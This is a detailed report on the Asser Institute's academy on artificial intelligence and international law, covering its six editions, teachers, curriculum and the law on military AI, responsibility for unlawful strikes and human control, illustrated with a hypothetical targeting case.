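# The Asser Institute's Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law

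## What the academy is and when it was held

The Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law was a one-week training course that the T.M.C. Asser Instituut, a legal research centre in The Hague, ran once a year from 2019 to 2024. It introduced lawyers, policy staff, researchers and people from industry to artificial intelligence (AI) technology and the international law relevant to it, including human rights, the conduct of war and who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. In 2023 the institute moved the course from winter to spring and renamed it a spring academy, but kept numbering the editions in the same series.

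The week-long course last ran in April 2024, for its sixth edition, and is not open for enrolment at present. In May 2025 and May 2026, the institute instead ran a two-day short course on military AI with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which researches conflict and armaments. The Asser Institute has called the short course the academy in a two-day format, while SIPRI counts it as a course that began in 2025.

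### The institute and the subject

Nine Dutch universities with a shared interest in international law founded the Asser Institute in 1965, according to the institute's *Annual report 2024*. It is an independent foundation that works closely with the University of Amsterdam. Under a ten-year cooperation agreement that took effect in 2020, the two develop research and professional courses together, and the university pays the institute an annual contribution. The institute is small, with 53 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Besides research, it runs a publishing house, public lectures and training for judges, prosecutors, diplomats and students. The academy was part of this training.

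International law is the body of rules that states make, mainly through treaties and settled practice, to govern their dealings with one another and, in some fields, their treatment of people. International humanitarian law (IHL) is the part that governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what the parties may attack. Much of the legal argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems and AI decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack.

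The distinction matters because a person who activates an autonomous weapon system may not know which target it will strike, whereas a person using a decision-support system still approves the attack, though perhaps with little time to check the recommendation. According to the Asser Institute's summary of a 2024 online symposium, Marta Bo, an Asser researcher who regularly lectures at the academy, and Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University argued that the speed of decision-support software undermines the duty to verify targets.

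The academy covered more than warfare. On the course page for the first edition, Asser Institute's *[2019 Winter Academy] Artificial Intelligence and International Law*, the organisers argued that AI unsettles both basic legal concepts and systems of international governance, and that lawyers would have to rethink some legal notions in response.

### The six editions

The Asser Institute first announced the course in 2018. It proposed general sessions on matters such as legal personality, human control and responsibility, with autonomous weapon systems and other military uses of AI as the case study. By October, the Asser Institute (2018) had set the dates and broadened the outline to five themes, including armed conflict. The plan emphasised military uses of AI from the start, years before the short course covered only those uses.

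| Edition | Dates | Name | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11–15 February 2019 | Winter academy | In person, The Hague |
| Second | 20–24 January 2020 | Winter academy | In person, The Hague |
| Third | 10–12 and 17–19 February 2021 | Winter academy | Online, six days over two weeks |
| Fourth | 21–25 February 2022 | Winter academy | Online |
| Fifth | 27–31 March 2023 | Spring academy | In person, The Hague |
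| Sixth | 22–26 April 2024 | Spring academy | In person, The Hague |

The series began in February 2019, according to the Asser Institute's course page for the second edition. The page also links readers to a short report on the first edition.

Course pages show only that an edition was advertised, but there is stronger evidence that most of these editions took place. When the Asser Institute (2020) announced the third edition, it included comments from people who had attended the second. Its advertisement for the fourth included comments from 2021, and its annual report for 2024 confirms that the sixth took place. The evidence for 2022 and 2023 is weaker, consisting of detailed advance programmes and the institute's later numbering, which leaves no gap for a cancelled year.

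The two online editions, in 2021 and 2022, took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2021 edition ran for three days in each of two weeks, and the 2022 edition returned to a single working week. Board member Gert Grift wrote in the Asser Institute's *Annual report 2022* that the institute's events that year had been mainly online before people could meet in person again.

The fifth edition brought participants back to The Hague and introduced the new name, "Spring academy", which seems to reflect only a change of season. The Asser Institute's *[Spring academy] Artificial intelligence and international law*, the course page for 2023, identifies the course as the fifth edition and lists the same subjects in the same words as the year before. One sentence still promises a certificate to those who complete "this winter academy".

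The new name can cause confusion because the institute has also run another spring academy, on sustainability due diligence, the checks that companies make for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains. That course also began in 2019, according to the Asser Institute's 2024 booklet, *Annual training programmes*. In 2024 it ran from 8 to 12 April, two weeks before the AI academy, and dealt with digital tools. The institute held it again over four days in April 2025, with a day on how AI can help companies identify and evaluate risks. A 2025 "spring academy" with AI on the programme is probably that course.

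### Who built it

Bérénice Boutin, a senior researcher in international law at the institute, coordinated the academy. She studies how new technologies and international law affect each other, and she also headed the institute's research group on disruptive technologies in peace and security. The institute named her as coordinator on the course pages for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but she had been involved since the planning stage. In April 2018 Janne Nijman, then the institute's academic director, publicly thanked the Municipality of The Hague for scholarships to the first edition and told students to follow Boutin for news of when to apply. The institute included that message in its first notice of the course.

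Jonathan Kwik became the second coordinator for the 2024 edition, according to the Asser Institute's *[Spring academy] Artificial intelligence and international law* for that year. Kwik specialises in the law on the conduct of hostilities and wrote a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam on the lawful use of weapons with embedded AI. At the institute, Kwik worked on ELSA Lab Defence, a consortium under the Dutch research organisation TNO that studies ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. Both coordinators then had military AI as a main field of research, though the course still spent most of its time on other subjects.

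The academy drew heavily on a research project that Boutin led. DILEMA, short for Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence, began in September 2020 as a four-year project funded by the Dutch Research Council (NWO). The Asser Institute names Bo as a project leader alongside Boutin in its 2024 annual report. The researchers asked why human control over military technology matters, which military functions require it, and how engineers can design systems that stay within legal and ethical limits. The project's mix of law, philosophy and computer science resembles the academy's. The Asser Institute listed the 2021 and 2022 academies among DILEMA's news on the project's website.

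DILEMA started after the academy's second edition and changed who taught there. In 2019, only two of the 20 advertised speakers, Boutin and Bo, were the institute's own researchers. Over the following years, Sadjad Soltanzadeh, Klaudia Klonowska, Taylor Woodcock, Magdalena Pacholska and Tomasz Zurek joined the DILEMA team and then lectured at the academy. By 2022 the institute supplied six of the 15 advertised speakers, and in 2023 seven of 15, all connected with the project. In 2024 the number fell to four of 14. Zurek was still on the list but had moved to the University of Amsterdam.

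This was attractive for participants because their teachers were researching the questions they taught. It also made the course dependent on one research group for more than the sessions on war. In 2022, members of the DILEMA team taught the introductory material for the rest of the course, with Soltanzadeh covering the philosophy of technology and Zurek the technical introduction to AI. Outside lecturers were still the majority every year, and some returned repeatedly. Machiko Kanetake of Utrecht University, for example, was listed as a speaker in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and became the institute's academic director in July 2025.

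### What happened after April 2024

The Asser Institute's 2024 booklet lists six annual programmes, including the week-long AI academy. Its *Annual Training Programmes 2025* also lists six, but none is a week-long course on AI and international law. Five continue courses from the year before, on sustainability, sport, international criminal law, counter-terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The sixth is the short course with SIPRI, on 22 and 23 May 2025. The institute did not announce that the academy had ended in its training lists or in the accounts of training in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025.

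The short course looks like a replacement for the academy. In its annual report for 2025, the Asser Institute wrote that it had delivered the course "as the Institute's annual AI Spring Academy in a two-day format". It also listed the Asser Institute's *[Short course] International law and the governance of military AI* under spring academies on its website. Bo and Kwik, who had both lectured at the 2024 academy, taught the 2025 course with Laura Bruun and Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI.

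That one sentence in the annual report is not strong evidence. The institute wrote it after the event, and its 2025 brochure had advertised the programme simply as a short course, using "spring academy" only for the one on sustainability. The institute also did not present the short course as a seventh edition. SIPRI, announcing the course of 21 and 22 May 2026, wrote that it built on "the first edition of the course held in 2025", which excludes the six academies from the count.

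Both descriptions can be accurate. The short course took the academy's place in the institute's calendar, and the institute describes it as that year's academy. But the course lasts two days instead of five and covers only military AI, so it leaves out the academy's material on human rights and on AI in public administration.

The institute has given no reason for the change. DILEMA's four-year term, counted from September 2020, would have run out in the autumn of 2024, a few months after the last week-long edition. The course relied heavily on the project's researchers, so it may have become harder to staff, though this is a guess from the dates. The institute kept the week-long format for other subjects, so a general move away from it does not explain the change. The Asser Institute's *[Training programme] Disarmament and non-proliferation of WMD*, for instance, advertised five days on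 weapons of mass destruction for 26–30 October 2026.

The only sign of a further AI course in 2027 concerns the two-day format. After the May 2026 edition, the organisers updated the Asser Institute's *[Short course] Military AI* to say that registration "will be open next year" and invited interested people to leave their details. They gave no dates and did not mention a week-long academy.

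## What the week covered and how it changed

Every edition of the academy began with the technology and ended with governance, the rules and institutions through which states and others try to control how AI develops. Ethics, human rights, war and legal responsibility came in between. The organisers kept this broad outline for six years but repeatedly changed which subjects shared a day and how much time each received.

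The Asser Institute's *Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2019), a report on the first edition, is the fullest account of what lecturers told participants. Boutin wrote it with Kike Ajibade, an intern at the institute who also took the course, so it is an insiders' summary and does not assess the teaching. For later editions, the institute published timetables with titles and speakers, which show what the organisers planned to teach but little of what the lecturers said.

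In 2019 and 2020, the five days covered understanding AI, AI for good, armed conflict, responsibility, and governance. In 2021, the course ran online for six days, with separate days on ethics and human rights in place of "AI for good", and armed conflict widened to international security. When the course went back to five days in 2022, the organisers kept the day on human rights but replaced the days on ethics and responsibility with one on "current challenges", which covered subjects such as export controls and online speech. They used these five themes until the last edition.

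### The technology

Giovanni Sileno of the University of Amsterdam opened the first edition with the history of AI and four ways of approaching it. The Turing test approach checks whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's. Cognitive modelling is an attempt to reproduce how people think, the "laws of thought" approach relies on formal logic, and the rational agent approach is to build systems that choose the best action for a goal. The choice matters to lawyers in practice because a treaty on AI has to define AI.

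That afternoon Sileno taught an hour-long coding workshop for beginners, using free online tools and the family tree from *The Simpsons*. A family tree is a good first exercise in rule-based programming. The programmer enters who is whose parent and adds a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the program then identifies the grandparents. An hour is enough to show lawyers what a program looks like but not to teach them to write one, and Sileno gave participants resources for practising on their own.

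The coding workshop does not appear in later programmes. Sileno had two lecture slots in 2020, and in 2022 Tomasz Zurek followed a technical introduction with a demonstration. The Asser Institute's *Spring Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2023), the programme for the fifth edition, lists separate sessions by Zurek on knowledge-based systems and machine-learning systems. People write the facts and rules of a knowledge-based system, so an investigator can usually trace a decision back to a rule. A machine-learning system derives patterns from data, and even its developers may not know which pattern produced a given result.

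This second kind of system creates most of the difficulty for courts and regulators. In 2024 the organisers gave it its own technical session, in which Erman Acar of the University of Amsterdam taught interpretability and explainability. These overlapping terms refer to making a system's workings or its individual decisions understandable to people. By then the course had more technical content than in 2019 but less practice.

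### Ethics and human rights

Lecturers at the first edition disagreed about whether AI is a neutral tool. Sherif Elsayed-Ali, of the company Element AI, said that people could use it for good or evil and that it could not itself violate human rights. Haroon Sheikh, from a council that advises the Dutch government, thought it was a mistake to treat people and their technology as separate. Jeroen van den Hoven of TU Delft gave examples of objects with politics built into them, such as low overpasses, which can keep buses and the people who depend on them off a road.

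The disagreement affects who the law should bind. If AI is only a tool, rules can focus on its users, but if its design already favours some outcomes, the rules must also cover its developers. Vivian Ng of the University of Essex took the wider view and argued for applying human rights to the design, development and use of AI. Ng saw much in common between human rights and AI ethics, including an emphasis on dignity and transparency. But human rights law also offers an agreed way to define and assess harm, and procedures for holding someone to account.

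Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, then at Radboud University and the University of Amsterdam, described two studies of discrimination by online advertising systems. In one, searches for African-American names were much more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records than searches for typically white-sounding names. In the other, researchers created fake Gmail accounts and found that female users received fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than male users. He explained that such systems reproduce existing social patterns, and that their opacity makes it very hard to find where the discrimination comes from.

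Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to data protection law and non-discrimination law as areas that might help. Within data protection law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is especially relevant because it has rules on automated decisions. Non-discrimination law covers both direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Indirect discrimination is particularly relevant to AI because a system that never receives a person's ethnicity can still sort people by postcode. But victims who cannot see how a system works may not suspect they have a claim.

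He taught the subject again in 2021 and 2022, and it is still relevant. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has since warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

"AI for good" also included uses that help enforce the law. Dearbhla Minogue of the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) used the war in Yemen to explain why prosecutors struggle to prove war crimes. Witnesses forget, suffer from trauma or fear retribution, so courts need other evidence, such as videos posted online. GLAN and its partner Syrian Archive preserved such files using hashing, which gives each file a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and blockchain, a shared record that is hard to rewrite. Together, these help show a court that a video is the one investigators originally collected. Machine learning had a smaller part, as a possible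 way to search large archives.

Human rights had its own day from 2021, and the teaching turned more towards how governments use AI. The Asser Institute's *Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law 2021* (2021) includes a session by Sonja Bekker of Utrecht University on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague had stopped in 2020. Staff of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights taught in 2023 and 2024, and Daragh Murray covered facial recognition and policing in 2024.

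The return to The Hague also made study visits possible. The 2023 programme included a visit to the International Court of Justice, and the 2024 programme included one to Europol, the EU's police agency, at the end of the human rights day. Most editions had some group work. Participants debated responsibility for AI in 2019, had a half-hour slot for games and simulations in 2020, and discussed principles for AI in a closing workshop in 2023. The 2021 edition had no workshop, but the organisers set aside half an hour for questions after every lecture.

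### Governance and the Council of Europe treaty

In 2019 the governance day was mostly about politics. Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies compared the AI programmes of China, the United States, Russia and Europe. Haye Hazenberg of TU Delft considered what a digital democracy might look like, and objected to laws that enforce and adapt themselves because they would turn past injustice into algorithmic injustice. Irakli Beridze of UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, said that states were reluctant to restrict AI research for fear of falling behind competitors. UN bodies had set up expert groups but had not yet made concrete decisions.

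International rules on AI were mostly still to come at that point. The Asser Institute's advance programme also listed a session by van den Hoven on EU governance. The report doesn't mention the session, so it probably did not take place, but van den Hoven was scheduled to teach European governance the following year.

From 2022 the organisers could draw on a real treaty negotiation. Zoltán Turbék, a Hungarian diplomat, was on the programme three years running with a session on drafting a legal framework for AI. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Mr Zoltán Turbék*, he had co-chaired a working group of the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) from 2019 to 2021. He then joined the committee that wrote the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

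The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it asked CAHAI to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and in 2022 a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began to draft one, according to the Council of Europe. Turbék's three sessions fell at different stages of this work:

- **February 2022:** CAHAI had just submitted its proposals, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022).
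- **March 2023:** The new committee had a first text to negotiate from, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which its chair had prepared.
- **April 2024:** The committee had approved the final text in March, and the organisation's ministers were about to adopt it in May. The organisers gave Turbék two hours, the longest of the course's own teaching sessions that week.

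CAHAI proposed binding rules for public bodies and private companies alike, but the negotiators gave up part of this in the finished treaty. The treaty requires states to apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private activity, a state may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the rules directly, while the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

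CAHAI also proposed sorting AI systems into risk classes and possibly banning those that posed an unacceptable risk. It drew attention to some uses of biometrics and social scoring. The treaty has no list of classes or banned uses. States must identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider for themselves whether any use calls for a ban. CAHAI had recommended a right to human review of decisions by public authorities. The treaty instead requires states to give people enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain.

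Other duties remained, including measures against the kind of discrimination Zuiderveen Borgesius had described. The treaty also defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, a definition that does not compare machines to people.

States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises this as a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, since under the same clause such activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. But the treaty itself adds little protection there, and it excludes national defence altogether. CAHAI had accepted that limit from the start because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes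 defence. The academy's main example of AI law-making therefore did not directly apply to the weapons that participants had studied earlier in the week.

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. No EU country, including Hungary, has signed separately, although the EU has declared that the treaty will apply throughout its territory.

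### AI safety

The academy never devoted a day to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm or escaping human control. No session in any of the six programmes has "safety" or "alignment" in its title. The subject came up in the last lecture of 2019, when Beridze named four major risks: AI-enhanced crime, autonomous weapon systems, job losses and the existential risk of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

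Some later sessions came closer. Leon Kester of TNO had a slot on "Advanced Artificial Agents" in 2020 and 2021. Matthijs Maas of the University of Cambridge was listed for international AI governance in 2021, and for "Charting a Regime Architecture for AI Governance" in 2022 and 2023. A regime here is the set of treaties, institutions and shared expectations that governs an issue between states. Its architecture matters for safety because a single global body would respond to a dangerous new system differently from a patchwork of separate agreements.

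Maas was not on the 2024 programme. That year a researcher from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was due to teach a session on identifying and managing risks in AI systems. The course was mainly about existing law, with a session or two a year at most on the control of highly capable AI.

### How much of the course was military

The simplest measure is the number of taught sessions on the armed conflict day. The table counts every lecture, panel, debate, demonstration and workshop in the 2019 report and the later programmes, including the Asser Institute's *Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2020) and *2022 Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2022). It leaves out openings, closings, separate question periods, study visits and public events held alongside the course. The last column adds the lectures on state responsibility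 and individual criminal responsibility in the years when they were held on a different day.

| Year | All taught sessions | Armed conflict day | With responsibility lectures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | 4 (19%) | 6 (29%) |
| 2020 | 23 | 5 (22%) | 7 (30%) |
| 2021 | 17 | 3 (18%) | 5 (29%) |
| 2022 | 17 | 4 (24%) | 4 (24%) |
| 2023 | 18 | 4 (22%) | 4 (22%) |
| 2024 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 4 (27%) |

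The military share of sessions shows no upward trend when the two responsibility lectures are counted in every year. On the narrow count, it rises from 19% in 2019 to 27% in 2024, mostly because the organisers moved those lectures into the armed conflict day in 2022, where they replaced other sessions on war. Teaching hours give a similar result. The armed conflict day had 5.5 of 22.5 hours in 2019 and 5 of 20 in the Asser Institute's preliminary programme, *Spring Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law 2024* (2024).

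Neither count is exact. The 2021 figures include a lecture on border control, because the theme that year was international security. In 2019, Boutin's lecture on state responsibility covered AI in general, including private companies. Machiko Kanetake's lecture on accountability that year used autonomous weapons as its main example, but the table does not count it as military. Including it would raise the 2019 share to a third. The 2020 responsibility day probably dealt with weapons too, since Marta Bo taught criminal responsibility under the same title as in 2019.

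Military AI therefore made up between a fifth and a third of the academy, depending on the year and how it is counted. The academy was a general course on AI and international law, with war as a regular and substantial subject.

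## How the academy taught military AI and legal responsibility

In 2019, 2020 and 2024, Bérénice Boutin lectured at the academy on state responsibility for unlawful attacks, and Marta Bo lectured on individual criminal responsibility for them. Abhimanyu George Jain of the Graduate Institute in Geneva gave the 2019 lecture with Bo. All three have also published on the subject. Some of Bo's work comes from a four-year Swiss-funded project on criminal responsibility for war crimes involving autonomous weapon systems, as Gaeta and Bo explain in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the topic.

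The following hypothetical case, written for this report and not taken from the academy, illustrates the rules. An army flies a drone over a road and runs the video through an AI decision-support system, which marks vehicles it classifies as military. The system marks a civilian van, a commander approves a strike, and the missile kills the four civilians inside.

### Whether the strike was lawful

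In 2019, Jain introduced the law on attacks through an old division between "Hague law" and "Geneva law". Hague law covers the conduct of hostilities, including weapons and targets. Geneva law protects people who are in an enemy's power or no longer fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded. The Asser Institute's report on the 2019 edition reverses these definitions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains the main targeting rules, combines the two bodies of law.

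Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only fighters and military objectives. A vehicle is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amin Parsa of Lund University told academy participants in 2019 that armies used to recognise combatants by their uniforms but now often infer who they are from their relationships and other data. Software that marks vehicles as targets also works by inference, so it will sometimes be wrong.

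The rule on precautions deals with this risk. Before attacking, a commander must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the commander must treat them as one. When the software marks someone, how much doubt remains depends on more than the system's accuracy.

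Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road and 10 of them are military. The system finds 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly marks 5% of the 990 civilian vehicles as military.

| | Marked as military | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 49–50 | 940–941 | 990 |
| All vehicles | 58–59 | 941–942 | 1,000 |

The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 95% accurate, since it classifies about 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But only 9 of the 58 or 59 vehicles it marks as military are military, or about 15%. The false marks outnumber the true ones because far more of the vehicles are civilian. If half the vehicles were military, the same system would correctly mark 450 of them and wrongly mark 25 civilian vehicles, so about 95% of its marks would be right.

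On the civilian road, a mark is a poor reason to fire at a vehicle, though it is a good reason to look more closely. If the drone could have followed the van for another ten minutes, a commander who relied on the mark alone probably broke the rule on precautions. That could change if troops were under fire and had no time to check, because the law requires only feasible precautions. The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a commander who had seen only the 95% figure would have a better defence than one who knew how many marks were false.

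Proportionality is a separate test for attacks on military targets that may also harm civilians. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It cannot make a strike on a civilian van lawful, but the false mark would have distorted the commander's assessment. The strike would have seemed to offer a military advantage that did not exist, and the four passengers would have looked like fighters rather than civilians to count as expected harm.

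### Legal review before use

The army could have found the problem before it used the system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own legal review and need not publish the result. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a separate treaty through which states agree to ban or limit particular weapons, but the 2019 report wrongly describes its purpose as reviewing weapons under Article 36.

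The duty arguably covers the software in this case. Article 36 applies to means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and software that largely determines what an army attacks fits those words reasonably well. However, a program that puts marks on a screen is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a state might treat it as intelligence equipment that needs no review.

A useful review would look at how often the system makes false marks where the army intends to use it. The reviewers might approve it for a battlefield with few civilian vehicles but require a second source of information on an ordinary road. They would also need to repeat the tests after a major update, since retraining can change the system's errors.

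### When the state is responsible

Boutin based her 2019 lecture on the *Chorzów Factory* case, in which an international court held in the 1920s that a state must make reparation for breaking international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the modern rules in 2001. Under those rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

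Attribution is simple in the van case. The commander belongs to the armed forces, which are an organ of the state, so the commander's conduct counts as the state's, even if it went against orders. The software is equipment the commander used. With an autonomous weapon system, perhaps nobody chose the particular target, but a member of the armed forces still decided to activate the weapon.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Magdalena Pacholska, then at the Asser Institute, argued that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility. Pacholska traced the difficulties to IHL itself, which does not make clear the legal consequences of a mistake. This uncertainty is the main obstacle to proving a breach in the case of the van. Some lawyers think that an attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed,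 while others would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Even if a court excused the mistake, the state could still be responsible for the commander's failure to make a feasible check.

The breach may also have happened months before the strike. Boutin's lecture covered duties of diligence in developing AI. Her paper *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines a state's responsibility for failing to ensure, before deployment, that a system complies with international law. It also covers military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, such as the software in this case.

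If the army had tested the system on a training range where half the vehicles were military, about 95% of its marks would have been right, and the testers might have approved it for general use. A commander who relied on that approval might have acted reasonably, but the state could still be responsible for the inadequate testing.

Boutin explained that a state is not directly responsible for private conduct unless the state directed it. It can be indirectly responsible if it fails to ensure that companies within its jurisdiction respect international norms. If a private company developed the software and hid poor test results, the state might therefore be responsible for failing to supervise the company, though not for the concealment itself.

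Holding a state responsible under international law usually requires another state to bring a claim, so victims' families may depend on their own government to do so, or on a domestic court that is willing to hear them. At the end of the 2019 academy's day on responsibility, participants debated how victims of autonomous weapon systems could obtain a remedy in practice.

### When a person is guilty of a war crime

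Boutin emphasised that state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility can both apply to the same attack. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on mens rea, the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Additional Protocol I, which requires states to prosecute its most serious breaches, uses the word "wilfully". Courts and commentators have read that word to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

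The difference matters most for a commander who suspected that the mark was wrong:

| What the commander knew | Under the Rome Statute | Under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| The van was civilian | Guilty | Guilty |
| Most marks were false, but the commander did not check | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, through recklessness |
| Nothing to suggest a mistake | Not guilty | Not guilty |

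In the second row, a prosecutor would have a stronger case if the commander had approved strikes on all 58 or 59 marked vehicles. Those strikes would have been practically certain to hit about 50 civilian vehicles. The prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore intended to hit them, because under the Rome Statute a person intends a consequence if they know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the crime is to direct an attack at civilians, and that the commander was aiming at a military vehicle every time.

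Bo told participants in 2019 that the Rome Statute's higher standard makes it difficult to prosecute attacks with fully autonomous weapon systems. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) extends the analysis to attacks in which AI supports a human decision, as in the case of the van. It considers whether courts could convict on a lower form of intent called dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication* notice about the article, this would help only in specific circumstances. Even this lower standard would often not be met, because sharing the work with a machine changes what people perceive and understand during targeting. For example, a commander who has learned to trust the software may never think about the risk of a false mark.

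Bo and Jain also suggested two other ways to hold someone responsible:

- **Command responsibility:** A military superior can be liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But someone under the superior's command must first have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. If the commander who approved the strike is innocent, the general above them is not liable on this basis either.
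- **Perpetration through another:** A person can commit a crime by using someone else to carry it out, even if that other person is innocent. If a technician deliberately set the system to mark civilian vans as military, the technician could be guilty of using the deceived commander to kill civilians. This does not help when the false mark was an honest error.

Autonomous weapon systems raise a further problem, because the operator may make no decision at the moment of attack. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. The post considers whether an operator who fails to suspend the attack is criminally responsible, and whether it matters that the operator foresaw the danger. Bo has written a separate article on such failures to act.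 The Asser Institute's *New publication* notice about it adds that nobody could be held accountable if people could not control the weapon at all.

### The disputed responsibility gap

These difficulties underlie the alleged responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007, according to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) described the gap as the absence of anyone with the required mens rea when an algorithm, or someone relying on one, carries out the act. By that definition, this case involves a responsibility gap even though the honest commander personally approved the strike.

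One reply is that the same thing happens without AI, since a soldier who mistakes a civilian van for a military one through binoculars is not guilty of a war crime either. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) responds to a 2023 article in which Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons. Bo rejected the claim that such weapons will be far more accurate than people, and disputed that there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them. Her position is compatible with her earlier work, since states could close part of the gap by making reckless attacks on civilians an international crime.

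Pacholska's argument supports a different reply, that the state that used the weapon can still be responsible even if no individual is guilty, so it is misleading to say that nobody is responsible. Diplomats have tended to answer that responsibility always lies with people, and the Graduate Institute reported an apparent consensus on this among states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. That answer rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify a person with the necessary mens rea.

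The van case therefore does show a gap, but only in criminal law. The gap is partly deliberate, because criminal law generally does not punish honest mistakes as war crimes. AI makes it more troubling because one design fault can cause the same mistake hundreds of times, while each commander who approves a strike sees only one mark.

### The 2019 panel on human control

Many proposals for preventing such mistakes depend on human control. The 2019 academy held a public panel on the subject, and the four speakers disagreed about what control means and how much is desirable.

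Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in a lecture earlier that day. On the panel, she argued that only a human can exercise the conscience that the principle of humanity requires. She adopted a demanding definition of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, under which the commander must actively think about the attack, be fully aware of the situation in the target area at the time, and be able to stop the attack quickly. A commander who approved the strike on the van after a glance at the screen would not meet this definition.

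Ozlem Ulgen of Birmingham City University wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, including the choice of test data and the commander's decision. She thought the popular phrase "meaningful human control" was useful only if people looked at what the operator does to keep control.

Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch armed forces and a researcher at TU Delft, doubted whether human control was the right concept but agreed that someone must be responsible for unintended consequences. She returned in 2020 to teach a session on human oversight in practice.

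Bart van den Bosch, a lieutenant colonel at the Netherlands Defence Academy, took the opposite position to O'Connell. He argued that if an AI system is objectively better at a task, it may be preferable to leave the task entirely to the machine. People are often unpredictable and make mistakes, and some decisions in war are too fast and complex for them. This is a serious objection to adding a human check by default, since a tired operator may make the results worse. But whether a system is better depends on how its performance is measured and where it is used. The system in the example classifies 95% of the vehicles on the road correctly, yet 85% of the vehicles it marks for attack are marked in error.

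### The UN talks after the November 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the CCW, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. They have still not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, states decided to continue work on a text until 2028.

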